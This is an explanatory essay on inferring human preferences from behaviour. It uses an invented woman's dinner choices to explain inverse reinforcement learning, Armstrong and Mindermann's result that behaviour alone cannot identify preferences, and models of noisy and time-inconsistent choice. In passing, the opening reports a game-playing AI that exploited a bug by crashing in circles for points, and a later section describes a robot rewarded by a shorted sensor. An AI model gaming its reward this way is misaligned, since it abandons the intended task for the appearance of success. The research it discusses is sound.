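# Inferring what people want: assumptions about human decision-making, internal models, and the synthesis of a reward

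## What goes into the procedure and what should come out

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from evidence about them, and stating it in a form a machine can act on. Economists have long done a version of this to predict how people will respond to prices and taxes. Artificial intelligence researchers also care about it because goals that engineers write by hand go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a program that learned to play the video game CoastRunners by collecting points. Instead of finishing the course, it exploited a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. For many everyday jobs, nobody has even a bad score to start from. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and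 machine-learning work, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. When people cannot write a goal down, a machine may be able to learn it from them.

The most plentiful evidence of what a person wants is her behaviour, such as what she buys, which road she takes home and what she eats. Her statements are evidence too, including answers to direct questions and unprompted promises and complaints. Recordings of her brain might one day add information that neither her behaviour nor her statements contain. Chatbot developers already rely on a narrow type of statement when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the system on the replies. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this method as drawing on several fields, including economics, philosophy and control engineering, each with its own assumptions about what a preference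 is.

The procedure should output a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Numbers are useful because a computer can search through courses of action for the one with the highest total.

### Dana's dinners

Dana is an invented person who, on 7 evenings in 10, orders a heavy takeaway instead of cooking. In the morning she tends to say she will cook. An engineer building a household assistant for her must decide what it should aim for.

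Perhaps Dana prefers takeaway, and what she says in the morning is habit. Perhaps she prefers to cook but gives in to temptation in the evening. Or she may be happy to cook but wrongly believe that the grocer is shut. Each explanation fits the seven evenings in ten, but each calls for different help. An assistant that places the order early would suit Dana if she prefers takeaway, but annoy her if she is giving in to temptation. If she is wrong about the grocer, she only needs to be told its opening hours.

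### States, planners and rewards

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, detailed enough for the decision at hand: it is evening, Dana is at home, there is no dinner yet. An action is something she can do in that state, here cook or order. The dynamics of the environment are the rules that give the probability of each next state after each action. A policy, which researchers write as π, is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. Part of Dana's policy is that in the evening state she orders with probability 0.7 and cooks with probability 0.3. (Economists use the same word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust warn their readers.)

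Between what Dana wants and what Dana does lies everything else about her: how far ahead she thinks, what she forgets, how tired she gets, which biases she has. All of that goes into the planner, p. A planner is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so that

p(R) = π.

The same planner generally produces a different policy when given a different reward. A perfectly rational planner would return the policy that earns the most reward, while a human planner returns something messier. Armstrong and Mindermann, who introduced this notation, use "decomposition" for any pair of planner and reward that together produce the observed policy. For convenience, they work with policies that pick one definite action in each state. Such policies can still cover behaviour that looks random, because a state can include the whole history so far.

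The engineer can observe π but not p or R, so she has one equation and two unknowns. The three explanations of Dana's dinners decompose the same policy in different ways. The first pairs a fairly rational planner with a reward that favours takeaway. The other two pair a reward that favours cooking with a planner that has either a weakness for temptation or a false belief about the grocer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy alone is never enough to identify the right pair.

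The equation leaves out what happens inside Dana's head, including her internal models. An internal model is a person's own mental representation of a situation, which she uses to predict and evaluate what could happen. Dana uses one when she pictures an hour at the stove, then the washing-up, and winces. Two people with identical policies could have quite different internal models, which is why some researchers hope to find preferences in internal models.

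Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and trains a policy by trial and error. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Assuming that the behaviour is optimal fixes the planner in advance, which leaves the reward as the only unknown. Even with this assumption, several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed.

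Dana's choices are hard to reconcile with the assumption that she plans optimally. An optimal planner would choose the same action every evening unless cooking and ordering were equally good, but Dana ordered on seven evenings and cooked on three. Economists usually explain such variation, as Rawat and Rust describe, by supposing that the person sees circumstances the observer does not. Maybe Dana slept well before the three evenings on which she cooked. That would make her choices rational, but it wouldn't explain why she announces a different plan in the morning.

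### Preference, reward, value, utility

Writers on this subject use four words that overlap, and confusing them causes real trouble.

A preference is a comparison, and Dana can prefer one thing to another without assigning a number to either. It is less obvious what she is comparing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Similarly, Dana may seem to want takeaway when she really wants an hour on the sofa, in which case an assistant that cooked for her would satisfy her just as well.

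According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that his colleagues define preference by choice alone and drop all reference to mental states, though economists largely did not follow him. His definition resolves the puzzle about Dana: she orders, so she prefers to order. But it also rules out the possibility that she is making a mistake, which is the reason for including a planner in the equation. Stuart Armstrong's essay *a theory of human values* instead defines preferences by mental states. In his account, a basic preference is a judgement inside a person's mental model that one outcome is better than another, or that some action was a mistake.

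A reward is a number for a single state or action, so it records how much more Dana wants one thing than another, which a bare comparison leaves out. Value, in the technical sense, is the reward that an agent can expect in total from some state onward. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, then the value of following policy π from state s₀ is the expected sum

V(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

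where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Tonight's takeaway can have the higher reward and still the lower value, if heavy dinners spoil the days that follow. None of this is the everyday sense of "values", as in honesty or family.

"Utility" is the loosest of the four terms. Economists sometimes use it to mean only a ranking, with numbers attached for convenience. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, it is a number assigned to each outcome so that a consistent agent picks the gamble with the highest average. As a rule of thumb, rewards score steps and utilities score whole outcomes, but many authors don't make this distinction. Rawat and Rust use "reward" and "utility" for the same function, and Armstrong remarks in *Full toy model for preference learning* that there is no reason to distinguish them in his example.

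All of these numbers may lose something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values, and that using a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common scale. When Dana says she wants to look after herself, she probably means more than a ranking of dinners. This is a fair worry about the form of the output, but the engineer still has the same practical problem, because the assistant has to choose what to do this evening.

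### Why not just copy her?

More simply, the engineer could record what Dana does in each state and train the assistant to do the same, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. This method has the large advantage of requiring no assumption about how rational Dana is. But the assistant would also copy her habits whether or not she wanted it to, so it would keep ordering a heavy takeaway on 7 evenings in 10.

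The usual argument for inferring a reward rather than copying a policy is that a reward transfers to new conditions. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy depends on the conditions in which it was recorded. If the takeaway closes, a table of Dana's habits has no entry for that evening, but a reward that scores taste, effort and health still ranks the remaining options. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a small demonstration in which a cloned policy could behave quite meaninglessly in a new environment, even from the same starting state. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a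 closed test track for a car that must later cope with city streets. On those streets the car should pursue the drivers' objective, because reproducing their movements would not help.

Economists want the same thing when they ask about a tax that no one has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data alone cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust summarise, first estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These results are only as reliable as the estimated preferences. Where a government has varied its taxes often enough, economists can make some of the same predictions from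 a plain statistical summary of behaviour, without assuming that people are rational.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They reported route recommendations 16 to 24 per cent better than before. So the method works at scale, at least for choosing a road, where people seldom say they will take one route and later take another.

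How well an inferred reward transfers to new environments depends on where the evidence came from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in a single environment identify the reward only in part, and the unknown part may be what matters in other environments. Watching the same expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity. Their algorithm chooses which environment to show the expert next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But the main guarantees assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and the error grows with any departure from that, so someone who watched Dana in a dozen towns might still not know whether she was giving in to temptation in all of them.

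A reward also allows a machine to do better than the person it learned from. In chess, where the reward is known, programs that played against themselves overtook every human player with a reward of only 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For rewards that a machine must infer, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a 2007 result by Syed and Schapire that one can find a policy which might outperform the human's. Matching someone's results can also be easier than matching her choices. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a setting in which a learner can earn as much reward as the demonstrator even though cloning the demonstrator is impossible. Likewise, an assistant could please Dana with any of a dozen dishes without being able to predict which one she would have picked.

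But "better" means better according to the inferred reward. If Dana orders takeaway only because she wrongly thinks the grocer is shut, an assistant that tells her it is open improves on her own decisions. If she prefers takeaway, an assistant that fills the fridge with vegetables is worse than one that copies her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in passing that a reward function can be easier to interpret than a policy. This matters perhaps most because Dana could look at the inferred reward and object if it is wrong.

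### The steps

Behaviour alone doesn't show what a person wants, so researchers first have to assume what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. They then model how the person decides and what she believes. Next, they look for preferences in her internal models, weigh these against one another, combine them into one reward function, and check the result before a machine acts on it. The fullest attempt at all of these steps is the research agenda that Stuart Armstrong published in 2019, when he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he divides the work into identifying the internal models, which supply fragments he calls partial preferences, and combining those fragments. He says people tend to have strong opinions about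 the second part because they can see how the pieces might fit together, but he thinks the first part matters more because it defines the pieces.

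## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Suppose the engineer has watched Dana long enough to predict every choice Dana would make in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this at the start of their proof, so that nothing in it depends on a shortage of data. The engineer knows the policy π and the environment, and she wants to find a planner p and a reward R with p(R) = π. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume for now that Dana orders takeaway every evening.

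### Any reward fits any behaviour

Nothing in the definition of a planner requires it to make good use of the reward. For example, a reward function might give Dana 1 point for each evening she cooks and nothing for ordering. The planner "whatever the reward, order takeaway" turns this reward into Dana's policy, and it would return the same policy for a reward given only for juggling. A planner that ignores its reward can be built this way for any policy, which proves the theorem that for every π and every R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, but it means that Dana's behaviour, however much of it the engineer sees, rules out no reward function.

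They then describe three "degenerate" decompositions, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person.

One of these accounts pairs the stubborn rule above, called the indifferent planner and written p_π, with a reward of 0 for everything. Dana then wants nothing, and her ordering is a reflex. An assistant that accepted this account would have no reason to choose one action over another.

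Another uses a greedy planner, p_g, which in each state takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with a reward R_π that gives 1 to whatever Dana does in that state and 0 to anything else. In the evening, ordering scores 1 and cooking scores 0, so the greedy planner orders. Under this interpretation, Dana is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets, so the assistant should place her order for her indefinitely. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong pointed out that the same reasoning would make every decision anyone ever made the best one available.

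The remaining pair of planner and reward reverses both signs. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). This turns the greedy planner into an anti-greedy one, which always takes the action with the lowest reward. The reward −R_π gives −1 to whatever Dana does and 0 to everything else. In the evening, ordering scores −1 and cooking scores 0, so the anti-greedy planner orders, just as Dana does. If this pair is correct, every decision Dana makes is wrong, and the assistant should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

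The double negative works for any planner, including sensible ones. If p(R) = π, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So every plausible account of Dana has a mirror image that reverses her preferences but predicts the same behaviour. In one plausible account, cooking is worth 1 to her and ordering 0, but in the evening temptation adds 2 to ordering, so she orders. In the mirror image, cooking is worth −1 to her and ordering 0, so she would rather order. Her planner flips the signs and she sets out to cook, but temptation again adds 2 to ordering, and she orders after all. The second account is absurd, because it has Dana trying and failing to deprive herself of the takeaway she wants, but it predicts every one of her dinners as well as the first does.

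Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning cannot fully determine an agent's reward. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is best, so this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing an optimal agent in enough environments resolves the other ambiguities left by observing it in only one. But observing Dana in more environments cannot distinguish her from her mirror image, because both have the same policy, which already specifies what she would do in every town she might move to.

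### What a wrong reward can cost

An engineer who can't identify the reward might still hope for an assistant that does tolerably well whatever Dana wants. The measure here is regret, the gap between the most reward that any policy could earn and the reward that the chosen policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a lower limit on this gap. They studied machines with faulty reward signals, such as a household robot that discovers its sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the signal carries no information about the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to Dana by treating her planner as the fault, so that her behaviour is a corrupted version of the behaviour that would serve her best.

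The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Let R take values between 0 and 1, and let R⁻ = 1 − R, which fits the evidence equally well. Over t steps, the totals that any policy earns under R and under R⁻ add up to t, so whatever it gains on one it loses on the other. Write M and m for the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R, and G for the total that the assistant's policy earns. Its regret under R is M − G. Under R⁻ the best possible total is t − m and the assistant earns t − G, which makes its regret G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy there is, choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound

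max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Suppose Dana wants either takeaway on all of the next ten evenings or home cooking on all ten, and an assistant doesn't know which. If it provides k takeaways, it loses 10 − k points if Dana wants takeaway and k points if Dana wants home cooking. Its best guarantee is to choose k = 5, which loses 5 points either way, half of the worst possible loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem that when the set of possible rewards is rich enough, every policy risks losing at least half of the attainable value.

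These are statements about the worst case, and they leave open how likely the worst case is. Someone who thinks it improbable that Dana is trying to make herself miserable will not lose much sleep over them. To use that thought, though, the engineer has to say how probable each planner is. In the notation of probability,

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the left side has no value until somebody supplies P(p). Statisticians in this position usually reach for Occam's razor and give simpler hypotheses more weight. "No free lunch" theorems, which show that no method succeeds on every conceivable problem, generally lose their sting once simpler hypotheses count for more. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this one doesn't.

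### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require makes the same predictions as general relativity. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but the choice makes no practical difference, because an engineer could build the same satellite with either theory. The choice does matter for preferences, because two accounts of Dana that predict the same behaviour lead to assistants that do opposite things.

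To apply Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses has high complexity because the shortest program is more or less a copy of the record.

No decomposition of a person's policy into a planner and a reward can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a few extra lines of code that run the planner on the reward would turn it into a program for the policy. If the shortest program for everything a person would ever do were a billion bits long (an invented figure), every decomposition that fits would need roughly a billion bits or more. The degenerate ones need hardly any more than that, because each consists of the policy plus a short wrapper,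 such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 point for doing this".

How short a wrapper is depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if four conversions each add at most c bits to the shortest program. Three of these turn any planner–reward pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth flips the signs of both the planner and the reward. They argue that any ordinary language should be c-reasonable for a small c, since even the greedy planner's search for the best action takes little more than a loop. For the proof, let (p, R) be the simplest pair that fits Dana's policy. Converting it to (p_π, 0) adds at most c bits, so (p_π, 0) is within c bits of the minimum, and so are the two greedy pairs. Flipping the signs also adds at most c bits, and flipping them twice restores the original, so the complexities of any pair and its mirror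 image differ by at most c bits.

This has been proved for reasonable languages. Armstrong and Mindermann only argue for the further claim that the sensible account of Dana is more complex than the degenerate ones. They label it Conjecture 9 and explain that a proof would need a precise definition of "sensible", and that anyone who could give one would already have solved the problem.

Their case for the conjecture begins with how much a sensible account of people must include. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. An account of those people has to include the size of the effect, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is more prone to it. Very little of this is obvious through introspection. The account also has to separate what people want from the mistakes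 they make, and people disagree about which is which. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which common choices break the standard theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for telling preferences from mistakes and have not found one.

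None of this is conclusive. Dana's policy includes everything she would say if asked, so a short instruction such as "use the account of herself that she would give after a week's thought" might pick out a fairly sensible pair while adding very few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a person's account of her own rationality changes with her history and with how the question is worded. But specifying one wording also takes few bits. Being short still doesn't justify choosing this instruction, because "use the opposite of that account" is just as short.

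The argument therefore does not depend heavily on the conjecture. If it is true, the razor favours the degenerate accounts. If it is false, the sensible account is also near the minimum complexity, but so are its mirror image and all three degenerate pairs. A more serious weakness is the size of c. The theorem counts any gap in complexity up to c as a tie, but under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, so a gap of 20 bits makes one account about a million times likelier than another. An anonymous referee of an earlier draft, submitted by Armstrong and Mindermann to NeurIPS 2018, objected that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound. The referee also initially found the assumption about the complexity of the sensible account unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. Even if c is large, this would only show that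 simplicity might strongly favour one account, not that the favoured account is likely to be right.

### Objections and replies

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves raise an objection to the definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of Dana and every other account takes millions of characters, and the theorem would be false in that language. There is no settled definition of a natural programming language, and although the complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, that constant can be arbitrarily large. However, the designer would already have to know the correct account to abbreviate it.

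Other proposals change what counts as simple, but none of these rules out both the indifferent planner and the greedy pairs. One counts running time as well as length. This does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy does. The greedy planner is slower because it has to consult Dana's whole policy once for every available action, but a little programming can remove the redundant work if the planner may inspect the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone fails because (p_π, 0) has the simplest reward possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone fails because the greedy planner is as simple as a planner can be.

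Requiring instead that the planner and the reward be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one can divide the complexity between the two in any proportion by splitting the states with a simple rule. For example, Dana could be modelled as acting on reflex, with no preferences, on odd dates and as a perfect optimiser on even ones. This model would meet the requirement but be useless for inferring what Dana wants. The requirement also doesn't exclude the mirror image, because changing the sign of a planner or a reward leaves it about as complex.

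Critics have also objected that the argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it has worked well. A complete history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways too, for instance by putting the whole history into the initial conditions and adding a law that reads it out. The comparison with the angels suggests an answer. Physicists want predictions, and every split that reproduces the history gives the same ones, but an assistant's actions depend on how it splits behaviour into preferences and decision-making.

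The most natural objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time. Dana's sister can probably tell whether Dana enjoys her takeaways, and two friends who watch her order will often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that it supports their conclusion. The theorem applies to human observers too, so if observers agree, they must share assumptions that none of them learned from observation. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong describes these as a capacity for empathy and a capacity for predicting behaviour, which are similar from one person to the next and let people infer preferences from behaviour. He concedes that trusting your gut is a good way for one person to read another, but adds that the capacities differ somewhat between cultures and would start to fail for people who had altered their own minds or for strange new beings such as AI systems.

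This reply seems right, though limited, and it makes the practical lesson milder than the theorem sounds. If people share most of the assumptions they need, engineers need to write those assumptions down or find a way for a machine to acquire them.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a similar difficulty, without a theorem, in what he called the easy goal inference problem. The solver has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered the problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

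Christiano argues that a machine can outperform an expert only if it has a model of the expert's mistakes. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of Dana would only reproduce her choices, including the takeaways. To improve on them, the assistant needs the error model to tell which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". He doubts that a machine could learn it in the usual way, because training for accuracy does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Asking what the human brain is really optimising would not help either. If that has a principled answer, he thinks it is probably reproductive success, which is not what Dana wants help with.

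The editor who reprinted Armstrong's post on the theorem, in the same series of essays as Christiano's, asked whether machine learning could recover the biases and the reward together. He summarised the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he does not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. Another referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft similarly defended existing methods, arguing that they perform well enough and come with some guarantees, even though they are not guaranteed to find the true reward.

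### When the economist assumes rationality

Economists have known a version of this problem for decades. They assume that a person is rational and try to infer from her choices her reward r, her discount factor β, and her beliefs about what will follow each action. Rawat and Rust say that her choices do not reveal these without further restrictions. They count 11 unknowns in a problem with two states and two actions, but a complete record of behaviour supplies only 2 numbers.

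Return to the Dana who orders on 7 evenings in 10. Let Q(s, a) be the total value she expects if she takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. Under the usual assumption about the unseen circumstances that sway her from one evening to the next,

log(π(order) / π(cook)) = Q(order) − Q(cook).

The left side is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So the economist learns that ordering is worth about 0.85 more to Dana than cooking, in units set by how strongly the unseen circumstances sway her, but not how much either is worth on its own. The economist also can't tell from this figure how much of the difference is tonight's pleasure and how much is the expected effect on later days.

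Some of the rewards that fit are familiar. Setting r(s, a) = log π(a|s) always reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and it gives Dana −0.36 for ordering and −1.20 for cooking. This is close kin to the greedy planner's R_π, since it credits her with wanting to act just as she acts. More generally, take any function h that assigns a number to each state. If r fits, then so does

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_{s′} h(s′) T(s′|s, a) − h(s),

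where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The extra terms work like a fee of h(s) in each state and an advance payment for the next one. Over time they cancel, apart from the fee for the starting state, which Dana can't affect. Her best policy is therefore the same.

The cancellation can fail if the environment changes. Suppose heavy takeaways tend to cause sluggish mornings. One reward function subtracts a point for each sluggish morning, while another subtracts the same expected amount when Dana orders. Observing her choices cannot distinguish the two. If the takeaway switches to light dinners and the sluggish mornings stop, the first reward function predicts that she will order more often and the second predicts no change. An economist who knows how much Dana minds paying a delivery surcharge can still predict its effect. The surcharge doesn't change the effects of dinner,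 so the extra terms still cancel and every reward function that fitted before predicts the same fall in orders. Rawat and Rust cite general results showing that some predictions hold even when the reward is only partly identified.

The discount factor, β, adds another ambiguity. If β is 0.9 and a sluggish morning lowers Dana's reward by 1 point, the discounted penalty for tonight's takeaway is 0.9. The penalty is the same if β is 0.45 and the morning lowers her reward by 2, so she could be patient and mind sluggish mornings a little, or impatient and mind them a lot. Economists often assume a value for β. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that data can identify it under certain restrictions on rewards, if the person's beliefs also match the true probabilities. Yao and colleagues later showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the discount factor and the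 rewards.

The standard way to identify the reward itself is to fix the value of one action in every state, which is exactly enough to recover every other reward once β and the beliefs are known. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that sets the value of quitting the story at zero. They warn that this step is "far from innocuous" because, if the fixed value is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but its predictions about new conditions may fail. Another option is to observe behaviour in a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the two environments' dynamics differ enough.

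These remedies can work. Rawat and Rust point to field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. But all these remedies keep the planner fixed, and Rawat and Rust admit that this planner isn't quite the right one. They observe that a chess program can beat every human alive, so humans are evidently not perfect optimisers, and that economists and computer scientists have done relatively little to adapt their methods to people who optimise imperfectly.

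### What makes an assumption normative

Most of the engineer's many assumptions about Dana will be ordinary guesses about facts. For example, she may assume that Dana would cook if the fridge were full. This is a claim about Dana's policy, so the engineer can test it by filling the fridge. But she cannot test the assumption that Dana really prefers to cook and that ordering takeaway is a lapse, because the mirror-image account predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this second kind of assumption normative. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone cannot establish it. They connect it with David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an additional premise.

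Asking Dana what she wants does not avoid the need for a normative assumption, because her answers are also behaviour and the policy already includes them. When she says in the morning that she regrets the takeaway, the engineer can treat her regret as a sign of a mistake. This normative assumption is reasonable and common, but an engineer who treated her regret as a morning ritual would predict the same words.

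Normative assumptions need not be controversial. A reader's comment beneath *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes two inferences a machine might make. One is that someone who drinks coffee every day would rather not, and drinks it only because she can't wake up otherwise. The other is that people who have never touched heroin are making a mistake, since after trying it they would act as though they wanted it. Both inferences can fit all the behaviour there is. Almost everyone finds the first possible and the second perverse, a judgement that relies on a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with plenty of data, will settle the rest.

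Evidence from inside the head may reduce how much anyone has to assume, as a poker example in their appendix suggests, but some assumptions are still needed. *Humans have no values* describes an agent whose entire program is known. It starts by pressing one button and changes to the other each time an outsider presses a switch, until it shuts off. Even the full program doesn't settle whether the agent wants the first button pressed and is corrupted by the switch, or wants to press whichever button the switch selects and takes the switch as an instruction.

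## Choosing a model of how people make decisions

The engineer cannot infer Dana's planner from her behaviour and so has to assume one. An ideal agent correctly works out the value of every action and takes the best. Researchers have proposed many planners, and most change one part of this calculation. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a family of such planners. For instance, an agent that gives too little weight to later rewards is short-sighted, and one that expects its actions to turn out better than they will is an optimist.

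### Optimal choice and noisy choice

A perfectly optimal planner always takes the action with the highest total value, Q(a). This model is a fair approximation of a practised person doing a simple task, but it can explain why Dana chooses different dinners on different evenings only if the two dinners are equally good.

Boltzmann rationality, the usual replacement, allows mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

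P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b)).

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best option. With two options, only the difference in Q matters. If β = 1 and Dana chooses takeaway on 7 evenings in 10, its Q is again about 0.85 higher than that of cooking. If she also gives later rewards their full weight, takeaway is what she wants, and we call this version of her the steady Dana.

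Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the Boltzmann rule to the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed that people choose options with probability proportional to their desirability. Roboticists now use the rule for cars and robot arms, among other things. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies it by supposing that all we know about a person is that her average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, and the one that assumes least else about her (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann rule, with a lower β for a larger ε. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents another derivation, by Ortega and Braun, in which the agent starts out indifferent, has limited energy for finding out which action is good, and does best within that limit by following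 the Boltzmann rule.

The maximum-entropy argument supports the rule when all we know about a person's mistakes is how much reward they lose on average. We often know more than that, and the same argument is then a reason to avoid the rule.

The Boltzmann rule is known to give too much weight to near-duplicate options. If a second delivery app lists the same kitchens as the first, two of Dana's three options are practically identical, yet the rule raises her predicted chance of ordering from 70 to 82 per cent. Bobu and colleagues tested this on people choosing a path round an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent of people went left. For another group, the researchers added two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23 per cent would go left, but 41 per cent did. The researchers' own rule, which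 divides each option's weight by the number of similar options, predicted 47.5 per cent. With 37 people in the second group, the result is clear evidence against the Boltzmann rule but only weak evidence for the replacement.

A worse defect for the engineer is that the rule treats mistakes as random. Random mistakes average out, so under the rule, whatever Dana does most often must be what she values most. That inference fails for someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't, because she makes the same mistake every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers an alternative that allows for such consistent errors. It also points out that no one can recover an unknown reward with a rule that fails to explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, and this applies to any planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person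 would need exact estimates of every action's value, which is an odd requirement in a model of people with limits. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) changes the quantity in the exponent from the sum of rewards to regret, the shortfall from the best course available.

### Discounting and temptation

A discount function gives the weight of a reward that is t steps away. Under exponential discounting, the kind used so far, the weight is γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor earlier written β. Under hyperbolic discounting it is 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A person who discounts by 1/(1 + days) takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, she takes the $100 after all. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a switch. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse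 Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) takes this result from much older work, and cites many experiments in which the hyperbolic curve describes people better.

Now imagine a tempted Dana. Takeaway gives her 4 points at once and −6 three hours later, when she is lying awake with heartburn. Cooking gives her 1.65 at once. She discounts by 1/(1 + hours), so in the evening

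takeaway = 4 − 6/4 = 2.5,  cooking = 1.65.

The difference is 0.85, and with β = 1 she orders on 70 per cent of evenings, the same as the steady Dana. But without discounting, takeaway is worth −2 to her, which is 3.65 less than cooking. The two Danas would therefore need opposite kinds of help, even though their takeaway receipts would be the same.

More evenings will not separate them, but a different question will. Ask Dana in the morning, eight hours ahead, to make a binding choice of dinner. For the tempted Dana,

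takeaway = 4/9 − 6/12 ≈ −0.06,  cooking = 1.65/9 ≈ 0.18,

and she picks takeaway about 44 per cent of the time. The steady Dana still picks it 70 per cent of the time, because the delay means nothing to her. A couple of dozen mornings would probably be enough to tell 44 from 70.

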